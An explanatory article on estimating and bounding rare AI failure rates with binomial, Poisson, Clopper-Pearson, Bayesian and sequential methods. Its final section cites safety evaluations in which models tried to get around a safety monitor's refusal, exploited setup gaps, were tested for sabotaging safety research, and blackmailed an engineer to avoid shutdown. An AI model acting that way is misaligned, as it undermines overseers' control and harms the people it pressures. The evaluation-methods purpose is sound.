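# Statistical power and sample size for rare AI failure rates and the ratios between them

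## Failure rates, condition effects and what a sample can show

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated population of uses, ends in a specified failure. Some failures are so rare that a tester can run a system hundreds of times and see none. They still matter because people use these systems so often. A provider that handles ten million requests a day can expect a one-in-a-million failure about ten times a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, at large scale, improbable events are certain to happen eventually.

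In about 1 of 1,000 software tasks, a hypothetical coding assistant writes a secret key (a string of characters that gives a program access to a service) into a log file that other people can read. The engineers who run the assistant suspect that long conversations triple that rate.

A trial is one graded run of the system, which either fails or does not. Here, each trial is one task, which a grader (a person, a program or another model) checks for a leaked key. The failure rate, p, is 0.001 for tasks in short conversations, which serve as the baseline. A condition is a feature of the input or setting that may change the failure rate, such as a long conversation. The rate ratio, R, is the failure rate under the condition divided by the baseline failure rate. If the engineers are right, the rate in long conversations is 0.003 and R = 3.

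The suspicion is plausible, although the numbers are made up. OpenAI, in *Helping people when they need it most*, said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Medicine has a close parallel with real counts. McGill University's course notes *intensity rates* (2022) include a survey of needle-stick and similar injuries among 2,737 first-year hospital doctors in the United States. The doctors hurt themselves 1.31 times per 1,000 opportunities when they had worked through the previous night and 0.76 times when they had not, a rate ratio of about 1.7. The study's own analysis, which compared each doctor with himself or herself, gave 1.61.

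### A rate has a denominator

Calculating a failure rate requires both a count of failures and a measure of how many chances there were to fail. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. US regulators collect crash reports from operators, but an operator whose cars drive more miles, or in harder places, has more chances to crash, so the number of reports alone cannot rank the operators by safety. Raw counts of AI incidents have the same problem. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), they depend on how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm.

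Even with complete counts, the failure rate depends on the denominator. Suppose the coding assistant takes 50 responses to do a task, each developer gives it 20 tasks a week, and each failed task leaks one key. One leak per 1,000 tasks is then the same as one leak per 50,000 responses. It also means that about 2% of developers have a leak each week, since the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent tasks is 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02.

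OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates per user and per message, though for signs of distress in users rather than failures of the model. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of weekly users but in 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Someone who saw the two figures for either condition in separate news stories might think the problem had shrunk, sevenfold in the first case and fivefold in the second, when one figure counts users and the other counts messages.

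A failure rate depends on the population in the denominator as much as on the unit. If a fifth of the assistant's tasks come in long conversations, its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.003 = 0.0014. That rate will rise if users start having longer conversations, even if the assistant does not change. Testers also choose hard cases on purpose. In the same OpenAI post, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The other 8% are failures in conversations that OpenAI selected because models tend to fail on them, and OpenAI warned that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic.

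*Scoring What Matters* (2026) separates three targets for a failure rate: the rate on a single prompt, the average over a fixed bank of prompts, and the average over the population from which the prompts came. Running one prompt 10,000 times gives a precise rate for that prompt but little information about the next one, which may never fail or may fail every time. The correct error margin also depends on the target. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites work on repeated runs of coding problems in which the standard margin was about twice as wide as it should have been for the problems tested and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

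### The binomial and Poisson models

Suppose that each of n trials fails with the same probability p, and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on another. The number of failures, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. The average number of failures is np, and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is np(1 − p).

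When n is large and p is small, a simpler formula gives almost the same probabilities. It is the Poisson distribution, which needs only the expected count μ = np:

P(X = k) ≈ e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

If short-conversation tasks fail at a rate of p = 0.001, the expected number of failures in 1,000 tasks is μ = 1. Engineers who run 1,000 of these tasks have a 36.77% chance of seeing no failures by the binomial formula and 36.79% by the Poisson formula. Their chance of seeing three or more, which would make the rate look at least three times its true value, is 8.02% by the binomial formula and 8.03% by the Poisson formula.

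The Poisson formula also works when tasks have different failure probabilities, as long as each probability is small and the outcomes are independent. The independence assumption is more likely to be wrong, because runs that share a prompt tend to fail together. When they do, the failure count varies more than either model predicts.

### Precision follows the number of failures

The natural estimate of p is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, X/n. Its standard error, the typical size of its random miss, comes from the variance above. For a small p the factor (1 − p) is close to 1, so the standard deviation of the count is about √(np), and the standard error of the rate is √(np)/n. Dividing by p turns this into a relative error:

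relative standard error ≈ √(np) / (np) = 1/√(np)

The quantity np is the expected number of failures, but in practice testers use the number they observed. Ten failures give a relative standard error of about 32%, and a hundred give 10%. The relative error for ten failures is the same whether they came from 10,000 trials or 10 million, even though the estimated rate is far smaller in the second case.

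| Failures seen | Relative standard error | Trials needed on average, if p = 1 in 1,000 | 95% interval for the rate, per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 10 | 32% | 10,000 | 0.48 to 1.84 |
| 20 | 22% | 20,000 | 0.61 to 1.54 |
| 100 | 10% | 100,000 | 0.81 to 1.22 |

According to the McGill notes, Abbe worked out in 1879 how many blood cells a microscopist had to count to estimate their concentration within a given error. In *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula for US death rates, and population size cancels out of it. For data up to 2022, the National Center for Health Statistics printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, which corresponds to a relative standard error of 23% or more. An AI failure rate based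 on four failures would fall well below this cutoff, which Kochanek and colleagues call convenient and somewhat arbitrary.

The formula applies to published AI results. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) note in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and that the monitor flagged 0.17% of them. If each prompt had one answer, that is about 170 flags, which gives a relative error of roughly 8% from random variation. This figure doesn't account for answers the monitor misclassified. If the rate had been a hundred times lower, the same test would have produced one or two flags, too few to estimate the rate with any precision.

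With few failures, a symmetric "plus or minus" around the estimate is misleading because the uncertainty is lopsided. One failure in 1,000 tasks is compatible with a true rate more than five times the observed rate, as the table shows, but the true rate cannot be below zero. CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates* notes that the common symmetric interval, the Wald interval, contains the true proportion less often than its stated 95%. With no failures, the relative error is undefined, so the tester needs an upper bound instead, usually estimated with the rule of three (about 3/n).

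### Confidence bound, significance level and power

Say the engineers run 10,000 tasks in short conversations and find ten leaked keys. Their estimate is 1 per 1,000. To get an upper bound, they ask how high the true rate could be before ten or fewer failures became a surprise, with "surprise" meaning a chance of 5%. The McGill notes contain a table of exact Poisson limits, which puts the answer at an expected count of 16.96. Dividing by 10,000 gives an upper bound of 1.7 per 1,000. (The table above has 1.84 for the same data because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.)

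The 95% means that if many teams ran such tests and computed their bounds in this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate. Saying that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below 1.7 per 1,000 would also require a judgment about which rates were plausible before the test. Kochanek and colleagues mistake the 95% for this kind of probability in one part of their document, though they describe it correctly in another.

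Significance level and power describe a rule for deciding between two possibilities. Suppose the engineers already know from a very large log that the baseline failure rate is 1 per 1,000, and now run 3,000 tasks in long conversations. They expect 3 failures if length makes no difference and 9 if it triples the rate. They decide in advance to announce an effect if they see 7 or more failures.

The significance level is the chance of a false alarm that the engineers will accept when there is no effect, by convention 5%. With an expected count of 3, six or more failures occur 8.4% of the time and seven or more occur 3.3% of the time, so the threshold has to be seven. Power is the chance that the study finds an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. A tripling raises the expected count to 9, which gives seven or more failures 79% of the time. The power against a tripling is therefore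 79%, and the engineers would miss it in the other 21% of studies. With 1,000 tasks instead of 3,000, the threshold drops to four failures and the power to 35%, so a result of "no significant effect" would be only weak evidence against a tripling.

Power is always calculated for an assumed effect size, and the required sample size can depend heavily on that assumption. *KinyaMed* (2026) gives an example with more common errors. Showing with 80% power that a system misses fewer than 9% of critical cases requires 145 test cases if the true miss rate is 3%, 365 if it is 5% and 1,535 if it is 7%. When the number of trials is already fixed, a tester can instead calculate the minimum detectable effect, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the smallest difference that the experiment can reliably tell from noise.

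### Bounding, estimating and comparing

A tester may want to know whether a failure rate is below some limit, how large it is, or whether a condition changes it. These questions require different numbers of trials.

Bounding a failure rate takes the fewest tasks. If 3,000 short-conversation tasks produce three leaked keys, the upper bound is 2.6 per 1,000, and a company that only needs to know whether the rate is under 3 per 1,000 can stop there. Estimating the rate to within a relative standard error of 10% takes 100 failures, or about 100,000 tasks at the observed rate.

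Comparing two failure rates is harder than bounding one because both counts are uncertain. The usual method works with the logarithm of the rate ratio, whose standard error is √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of failures in the two groups. The smaller count therefore contributes most of the error. With 8,000 short and 8,000 long conversations, the engineers expect 8 failures and 24, which gives a standard error of 0.41. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, or about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which gives a power of roughly 80%. Detecting even a threefold increase therefore takes about 16,000 trials, compared with 3,000 for a useful bound. The earlier test needed only 3,000 because the engineers took the baseline as known.

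A newspaper story in the McGill notes illustrates a comparison based on counts that are too small. In 1989 the Montreal Gazette reported that leukemia rates had tripled near a nuclear plant in Ontario. Researchers had found 2 cases where they expected 0.57, a ratio of 3.5, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to about 12.7. If there were no effect, two or more cases would occur 11% of the time. The story's last paragraph gave a far more precise result from near another plant, where researchers found 18 cases against 12.8 expected, a ratio of 1.4 with an interval from 0.8 to 2.2.

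Reichherzer and colleagues found the same gap with a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write comparisons of secret tokens that take the same time whatever the tokens are. They counted a failure whenever it wrote an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand trials per model usually produced no failures, which was enough to put an upper limit on each rate but not to show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Telling the two rates apart took a few hundred thousand trials in total. They required that the two 95% intervals not overlap, which Kochanek and colleagues describe as a conservative test. A direct test of the difference might have needed as few as half the trials, but that is still well over a hundred thousand.

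## How many trials it takes to bound a failure rate

Suppose the engineers add a filter that strips secret keys from log lines. They think it has cut the leak rate from 0.1% of tasks (1 in 1,000) to 0.02% (1 in 5,000). Their company will release the new version only if a test shows that the rate is below 0.1%. In the simplest test, the engineers choose a number of tasks in advance, run them all, and pass the assistant if no task leaks a key.

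### The rule of three

If each task leaks a key with probability p, then a single task is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The shortcut comes from taking the logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n.

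To plan a test, the engineers solve for the number of trials instead: n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) gives the same formula and adds that no number of failure-free trials justifies claiming that p is exactly zero. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05. Since ln 0.01 = −4.605, the bound becomes 4.6/n and the test needs about 54% more trials.

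| Rate to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These counts assume independent trials, so a test that reuses prompts needs more.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in 1983, in an article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell an example from it in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent, used to make tissue visible on scans, caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167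 patients.

Twelve years later, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same reminder in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Applying 3/n to each series gave upper bounds from 0.4% to 12% of operations. They called it premature or even irresponsible to declare such an operation the method of choice based on one series.

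The shortcut 3/n is slightly too high in small samples. With 20 trials it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%. In a letter in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact value from three trials upward. At 3,000 trials, 3/n is only 0.2% too high, so testers of rare AI failures can ignore the correction.

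An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest estimating the rate as 2/(5n) after n trials with no failures, for comparing a new procedure with an old one. In one example, a hospital had about 2 complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then changed its procedure and had none in the next 125. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the new rate, while 2/(5n) gives an estimate of 0.32%. Quigley and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the change reduced the risk. That reads too much into the data, because at the old rate, 125 insertions would have gone without a complication 61% of the time.

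### When some trials fail

The earlier bound for ten leaks in 10,000 tasks followed the same reasoning. For x failures in n trials, the upper bound is the value of p that solves:

P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x

When x = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which gives the rule of three again. The bound is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval. The abstract of *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) mentions charts for reading off the limits and planning sample sizes.

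For rare failures, the Poisson formula gives nearly the same answer. The bound is a multiplier divided by n, and the multiplier depends only on x. For zero to four failures, the multipliers are 3.00, 4.74, 6.30, 7.75 and 9.15. If the engineers run 10,000 tasks and find two leaks, their upper bound is 6.30/10,000, or 0.063%. Statistical software usually reports a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end after a run with no failures is about 3.7/n. A tester who mistakes that for the one-sided bound will run more trials than necessary.

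The Clopper-Pearson bound is exact in the sense that it lies above the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Because failure counts are whole numbers, the probability is usually higher than 95%. With 10,000 tasks and a true rate of 0.1%, the bound falls below the true rate only if the engineers see four leaks or fewer, which happens 2.9% of the time. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that some regulators require exact intervals because of this guarantee, and that the guarantee makes the intervals wider.

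### Why the normal interval fails

The normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate. After a clean run p̂ is zero, so the term under the root is zero and the interval has no width. Taken literally, that interval would mean that one clean task proves the assistant never leaks a key. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events* (1997) warns medical researchers that the common approximate methods do not apply when they see no adverse events, and that studies commonly leave the interval out.

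At a true leak rate of 0.1%, 37% of 1,000-task tests find no leaks. The "95%" interval misses the true rate in all of those tests, so it contains the true rate at most 63% of the time. The interval can also miss the true rate when a test finds leaks, and adding tasks can make it less reliable. With 2,959 tasks, it contains the true rate about 94% of the time. With 2,960, it does so only 79% of the time, because the interval after exactly one leak, a common result, then ends just below the true rate.

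Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the normal interval at the sizes of small language-model benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 sets of results for each accuracy with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well even in small samples, as did the Wilson interval, another approximation that keeps some width at zero failures. On real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended outside the possible range of 0 to 1.

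They drew the simulated systems' accuracies evenly from the whole range, so few of the systems had low failure rates. In extra runs for single models, they fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%, so the lowest failure rate in those runs was 5%. Their 92.5% is therefore weak evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, where the calculation above gives 63%.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson, which they find too wide in practice. But after a clean run of n trials, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n. An assistant with exactly that failure rate would have a clean run 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% the tester intended. When a release decision depends on the bound, the Clopper-Pearson guarantee is worth the few extra trials.

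### The chance that a good system fails the test

An assistant that leaks at the 0.1% limit has only a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test of 2,995 tasks, but the test often fails assistants well within the limit too. If the filter works as the engineers believe, the true rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, and they should expect 0.6 leaks during the test. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, so the assistant would fail almost half the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a leak rate of about 1.7 per 100,000, or 1/58 of the limit.

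The engineers can solve this by running more tasks and allowing some failures. They choose the number of tasks and the number of allowed failures in advance, in what is called an acceptance plan. Using the Clopper-Pearson multiplier for one failure, they need 4.744/0.001 = 4,744 tasks to allow one leak and still show a rate below 0.1%.

| Failures allowed | Multiplier | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the rate is 0.02% |
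|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,744 | 75% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,296 | 87% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7,754 | 93% |
| 4 | 9.15 | 9,154 | 96% |

Under every plan in the table, an assistant at the 0.1% limit passes about 5% of the time. Allowing one leak instead of none requires about 1,750 more tasks and raises the chance that a good assistant, one at 0.02%, passes from 55% to 75%. If the company wants no more than a 5% chance of each mistake (passing an assistant at 0.1% or failing one at 0.02%), the smallest plan that works allows four leaks.

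The number of tasks needed also depends on the gap between the true rate and the limit. If the filter had only halved the leak rate, to 0.05%, a plan with a 5% chance of error each way would need about 31,400 tasks and would allow up to 22 leaks. Engineers who expect to pass by a small margin may save effort by improving the assistant before testing it.

### Bounds that start from a prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test. Updating the prior with the test results gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. The 95% upper bound is the rate below which 95% of the posterior probability lies.

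The usual prior for a failure rate is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which carries about as much information as a + b trials, a of them failures. After n clean trials, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Jovanovic and Levy showed in 1997 that this prior gives an upper bound of about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common choice for someone claiming no prior knowledge, and it gives a bound of about 1.92/n.

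With the Jeffreys prior, the engineers could claim a rate below 0.1% after about 1,920 tasks without a failure, instead of 2,995. An assistant whose true rate is 0.1% has a 15% chance of completing that many without a failure. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors in the same family, Beta(a, a) with a closer to zero, can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. They argue that priors giving such different bounds cannot all be uninformative. Each of these priors also puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%, which nobody believes about a contrast agent or a coding assistant.

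Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they set the prior's average to the old agent's risk of 0.15% and allowed a 5% chance that the new risk was above 0.75%. The matching beta distribution is Beta(0.042, 27.96), which is equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, this prior gives an upper bound of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% by the rule of three. When they kept the same average and varied the prior's strength from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients, the bound never went above 0.4%.

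The sixteenfold gap comes almost entirely from the prior. That beta distribution has the requested average and upper limit, but it also gives about even odds that the new agent causes a reaction in fewer than one patient in 500 million, which few doctors would have accepted before the study. More generally, with a Beta(1, b) prior, the bound after n clean trials is about 3/(n + b), so an engineer who chose b = 2,995 could claim a leak rate below 0.1% without running any tasks.

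Bowyer and colleagues raise the same objection for language models. An informative prior can narrow the interval, but the knowledge needed to choose one is usually missing or unreliable, and an arbitrary prior will bias the result. In the coding example, the obvious source for a prior is the previous version's record, but the filter may have changed the behavior that record describes.

Using the upper bound as the estimate of a failure rate can make a related risk look too small. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe the case of one author's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. It was the test's first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate. They calculate that it was 100% if that rate was zero, 4.9% if it was 1 in 13,000, and below 2% if it was the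 upper bound of 3 in 13,000. Using their own prior, they put the chance at 5.3%.

In the second of the 2002 letters, Eddings proposed an alternative that needs no prior, which is to report every rate that makes the results at least 1/k times as probable as the best-fitting rate does. After a run with no failures, the best-fitting rate is zero, and k = 20 gives exactly the same bound as a 95% confidence limit. In reply, Winkler agreed that researchers should report how probable the data are at each rate, but he also wanted them to commit to a prior, report the posterior, and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. For a release decision, a sensible compromise is to publish the Clopper-Pearson bound alongside any Bayesian one, so readers can see how much the prior contributes.

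### Extending a test or stopping it early

The 5% in an acceptance plan holds only if the engineers fix the number of tasks before they start. Suppose they plan 2,995 tasks, find one leak, and continue to 4,744 because the table allows one leak there. An assistant at the 0.1% limit has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage. It also has a 15% chance of leaking exactly once in the first 2,995 tasks and then a 17% chance of completing the next 1,749 without a leak, which adds 2.6 percentage points and brings its total chance of passing to 7.6%. If the engineers would also continue to 6,296 tasks after a second leak, the total is 9.4%. With no limit on the number of extensions, an assistant at the limit would eventually pass.

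Some test plans let the length of a test depend on its results without breaking the guarantee. In 1945, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane described a plan that fixes the number of failures and lets the number of trials vary. The tester runs trials until the rth failure, on trial N, and estimates the failure rate as (r − 1)/(N − 1). Subtracting 1 from both numbers corrects for the last trial always being a failure.

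For rare failures, the relative standard error of Haldane's estimate is about 1/√(r − 2), whatever the true rate. A tester who waits for 102 failures can therefore expect a relative standard error of about 10% without knowing the rate beforehand. The upper bound is also slightly lower, because it uses the multiplier for r − 1 failures. If the tenth leak comes on task 10,000, the bound is 1.57 per 1,000, compared with 1.70 for ten leaks in a fixed 10,000 tasks. The drawback is that the tester can't know in advance how long the test will take. Ten leaks take 10,000 tasks on average at a rate of 0.1% and 50,000 at 0.02%.

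### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published his sequential probability ratio test in the same year. Chang calls it the standard tool for deciding between two failure rates chosen in advance. After each task, the engineers calculate the probability of the results so far if the failure rate were 0.1% and if it were 0.02%. They divide the first by the second and take the logarithm, which gives a running score that starts at zero.

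Each clean task lowers the score by 0.0008, because clean tasks are slightly more common at the lower rate. Each leak raises it by ln 5, or 1.61, because leaks are five times as common at the higher rate. For a 5% chance of error each way, Wald's thresholds are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.94. The engineers pass the assistant if the score reaches −2.94, fail it at +2.94, and otherwise run another task.

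A run with no leaks reaches the lower threshold after about 3,680 tasks. Each leak delays acceptance by about 2,010 tasks, so an assistant passes at about 5,690 tasks with one leak and about 7,700 with two. The assistant fails if it leaks twice in the first 343 tasks, three times in the first 2,353 or four times in the first 4,364, with the limit rising by about 2,010 tasks for each further leak.

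If the true rate is 0.02%, Wald's formula gives an average test length of about 5,500 tasks, compared with 9,154 for the fixed plan with similar error rates. The formula ignores that a final leak can carry the score well past the upper threshold, and a direct calculation gives an average nearer 5,800. By the same calculation, the test has a 2.9% chance of failing a good assistant and a 5.1% chance of passing one whose rate is at the limit. The 5.1% is slightly over the target because Wald's thresholds are approximate.

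The saving is smaller for rates between the two targets. At about 0.05%, where the evidence favors neither target, the average rises to roughly 8,000 tasks. Run lengths also vary a lot. Even at a true rate of 0.02%, about one run in seven lasts longer than the 9,154 tasks of the fixed plan, so the engineers need to budget for a long test. If the money runs out before the test ends, the test is inconclusive.

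### Confidence sequences

Wald's test ends in a decision between two rates. A 95% confidence sequence instead gives an upper bound after every trial, with at most a 5% chance that any of these bounds ever falls below the true rate. Chang uses this to prove that a tester who stops as soon as the bound drops below a limit has at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the true rate is below that limit, however the tester decides when to look.

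Wald's ratio is a simple way to build one. The engineers guess a low rate, here 0.02%. For any higher rate p, they divide the probability of their results at the guessed rate by the probability of the same results at p. If p is the true rate, this ratio averages 1 after any number of tasks, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The engineers can therefore rule out every p for which the ratio has reached 20.

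The resulting upper bound after n clean tasks is about 0.0002 + 3/n. Bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,740 clean tasks, a quarter more than the rule of three requires. With one leak it takes about 5,750 tasks, compared with 4,744 under the fixed plans, and with two leaks about 7,760, compared with 6,296. In exchange, the engineers can check the results after every task, extend the test after a leak, or stop when the budget runs out, and the bound at that point is still valid.

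A bad guess makes the test longer but doesn't invalidate the bound. If the engineers had guessed a failure rate of 0.05%, they would need about 5,990 clean tasks to bring the bound down to 0.1%. They can also avoid choosing a single rate by averaging the numerator over all possible rates, which takes about 8,060 clean tasks if they weight the rates by the Jeffreys prior.

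## What a test with no failures does and does not support

A system with a known failure rate can still show no failures in a test. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small language models use a software tool that was made to fail at random, at eight rates from 1 in 5 down to 1 in 10,000. At the three lowest rates (1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000), the tool did not fail in any of 90 batches of trials. Mao knew that the batches were too small, having set the rates, but most testers don't know the true rate and see only that there were no failures.

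### Published zeros as upper bounds

When a test finds no failures, readers can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate if the report gives the number of trials. For example, AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, its rate of harmful answers to such requests could still be as high as 0.57%, at 95% confidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the number of trials for some zero results but not for others. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, a monitor gave none of 54,218 tasks its highest severity rating, for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no falsified data labels in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm false labels would do. For three other zeros, the card's text gives percentages but no number of runs. In those tests, GPT-6 Astra never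 tried to get around a safety monitor's refusal, attacked a decoy server, or followed the malicious instructions on a simulated message board.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, also do not give the total number of runs in the text. They tested whether four models would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company and found no instances. A grading model flagged a few runs, but human reviewers read some of these and judged each one a false alarm.

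| Result with no failures | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on a test the size of AdvBench | 520 | 0.57%, or 1 in 174 |
| Misgrading by an anti-scheming version of o4-mini, as cited by Reichherzer and colleagues | 2,800 | 0.11%, or 1 in 935 |
| False labels by GPT-6 Astra when prompts explained the harm | 20,000 | 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700 |
| Highest-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 0.0055%, or 1 in 18,100 |
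| GPT-6 Astra getting around a monitor's refusal | Not in the text | Unknown |
| Sabotage in the UK AISI case study | Not in the text | Unknown |

When the number of runs isn't reported, another percentage from the same test can sometimes give a minimum. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to get around the monitor in 5% of runs and exploited gaps in its setup in 0.3%. A figure that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 runs. If GPT-6 Astra had no failures in only 286 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.0%. That would rule out the earlier model's 5% rate but not its 0.3% rate, because a model with a 0.3% failure rate would have a 42% chance of no failures in 286 runs.

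A reported failure rate of 0.0% may not mean there were no failures, since one failure in more than 2,000 trials also rounds to 0.0%. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, GPT-6 Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, and in 0.3% of runs with the policy. The policy should have made the model more careful, so the difference may well be due to chance.

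Large improvements are much easier to show. Anthropic tests whether its models will blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. A model with a 96% rate would have only a 4% chance of completing one run without blackmail, so one clean run is enough to reject that rate, while rejecting a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs.

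### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

An upper bound depends on how likely a clean record would be at the rate the tester wants to rule out. How much the record should change someone's mind also depends on how likely it would be at an acceptable rate. Call the unacceptable rate p₁ and the acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is:

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The odds of p₁ after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by Λ. The logarithm of Λ is the running score in Wald's sequential test.

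For the coding assistant with the new filter, p₁ is 0.1% and p₀ is 0.02%. The chance of seeing no failures in 2,995 tasks is 5% at the higher rate and 55% at the lower, so Λ is about 0.09, or 1/11. An engineer who began with even odds on the two rates should now give the higher rate a probability of 8%. One who began by thinking the higher rate nine times as likely as the lower should now give it 45%, which is too high to justify a release.

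### Kaur's boundary for benchmarks

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this ratio to public safety benchmarks. It is a single-author preprint, but its mathematics is simple enough to check. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of no failures in 520 prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰ = 0.594, which matches Kaur's 59.4%. The rest of Kaur's table, part of which follows, is also correct.

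| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur calls these percentages false-certification probabilities. Each is the chance that a system with the given failure rate passes, not the chance that a passing system has that rate.

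Kaur then asks when a benchmark can provide useful evidence at all. Suppose that the acceptable rate is a fraction r of the unacceptable one, that testers can afford N trials, and that they want a clean record to cut the odds of the higher rate to a fraction τ of what they were. They can do so only if the unacceptable rate is above roughly:

p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

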